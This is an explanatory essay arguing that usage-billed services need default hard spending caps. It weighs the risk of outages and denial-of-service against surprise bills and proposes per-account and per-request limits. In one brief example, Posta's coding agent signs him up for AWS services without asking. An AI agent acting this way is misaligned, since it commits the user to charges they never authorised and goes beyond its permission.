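Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that every service that charges by use should, by default, stop at a set amount. Customers could remove the cap by ticking a clearly worded box accepting responsibility for further charges. He says that coding agents make it easy to start programs that cost money, and that a warning email at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep.

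Experience with optional controls supports him. After his $18,000 bill, Davies found nine safety features that were all off by default. Customers have to know about a control to turn it on, and they often learn about it only after their first huge bill.

Agents strengthen the argument for default spending caps. Posta's agent signed him up for AWS services without asking. He couldn't have set a cap in advance on services he didn't know he would have, but a default cap would have applied from the start. Willison also hopes that agents will learn to recommend providers with hard caps and warn inexperienced users about providers that lack them.

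The main objection to a spend cap is that it can shut down a live service at the worst moment. Willison thinks most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to an unexpected bill of more than $10,000. That is probably true of someone running a hobby site, but a shop might lose more than $10,000 in sales during an outage on its busiest day.

A low cap also makes a site easier to take offline. At the price of Kelly and colleagues' photo function, about 800,000 requests would use up a $20 cap. The single machine in their test sent 130,000 requests an hour, so it could reach the cap in just over six hours. The owner would lose only $20, but the site would stay offline until the owner intervened or the month ended.

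In *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, Heaton (2026) proposes sorting services into those that should stop and those that must stay up. Tests, prototypes and internal tools should have hard caps, in separate accounts so that stopping them can't affect the live service. Each automated tool should have its own key and limit. For a service that must stay up, an alert should reach more than one person outside working hours and list who is allowed to act. Heaton's company sells advice on such arrangements, but much of this costs little to set up.

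This answers the objection for tests such as Milkie Way's scraper and DataChef's system. A reasonable default would therefore be to start new accounts with a low cap, which the owner raises or removes before launching a live service. Providers would still have to warn customers approaching the cap, because a small project can suddenly become popular, as Cara did.

Separate accounts aren't enough for an agent that serves customers directly. GetOnStack's agents were part of a live service, so a monthly cap low enough to stop their loop quickly might also have cut off users with ordinary questions. A spending limit on each user's request would work better, because it would end the stuck conversation after a few dollars and let everyone else keep using the service. The monthly cap could then be much higher, and would take effect only if many requests went wrong at once or the per-request limit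 failed.
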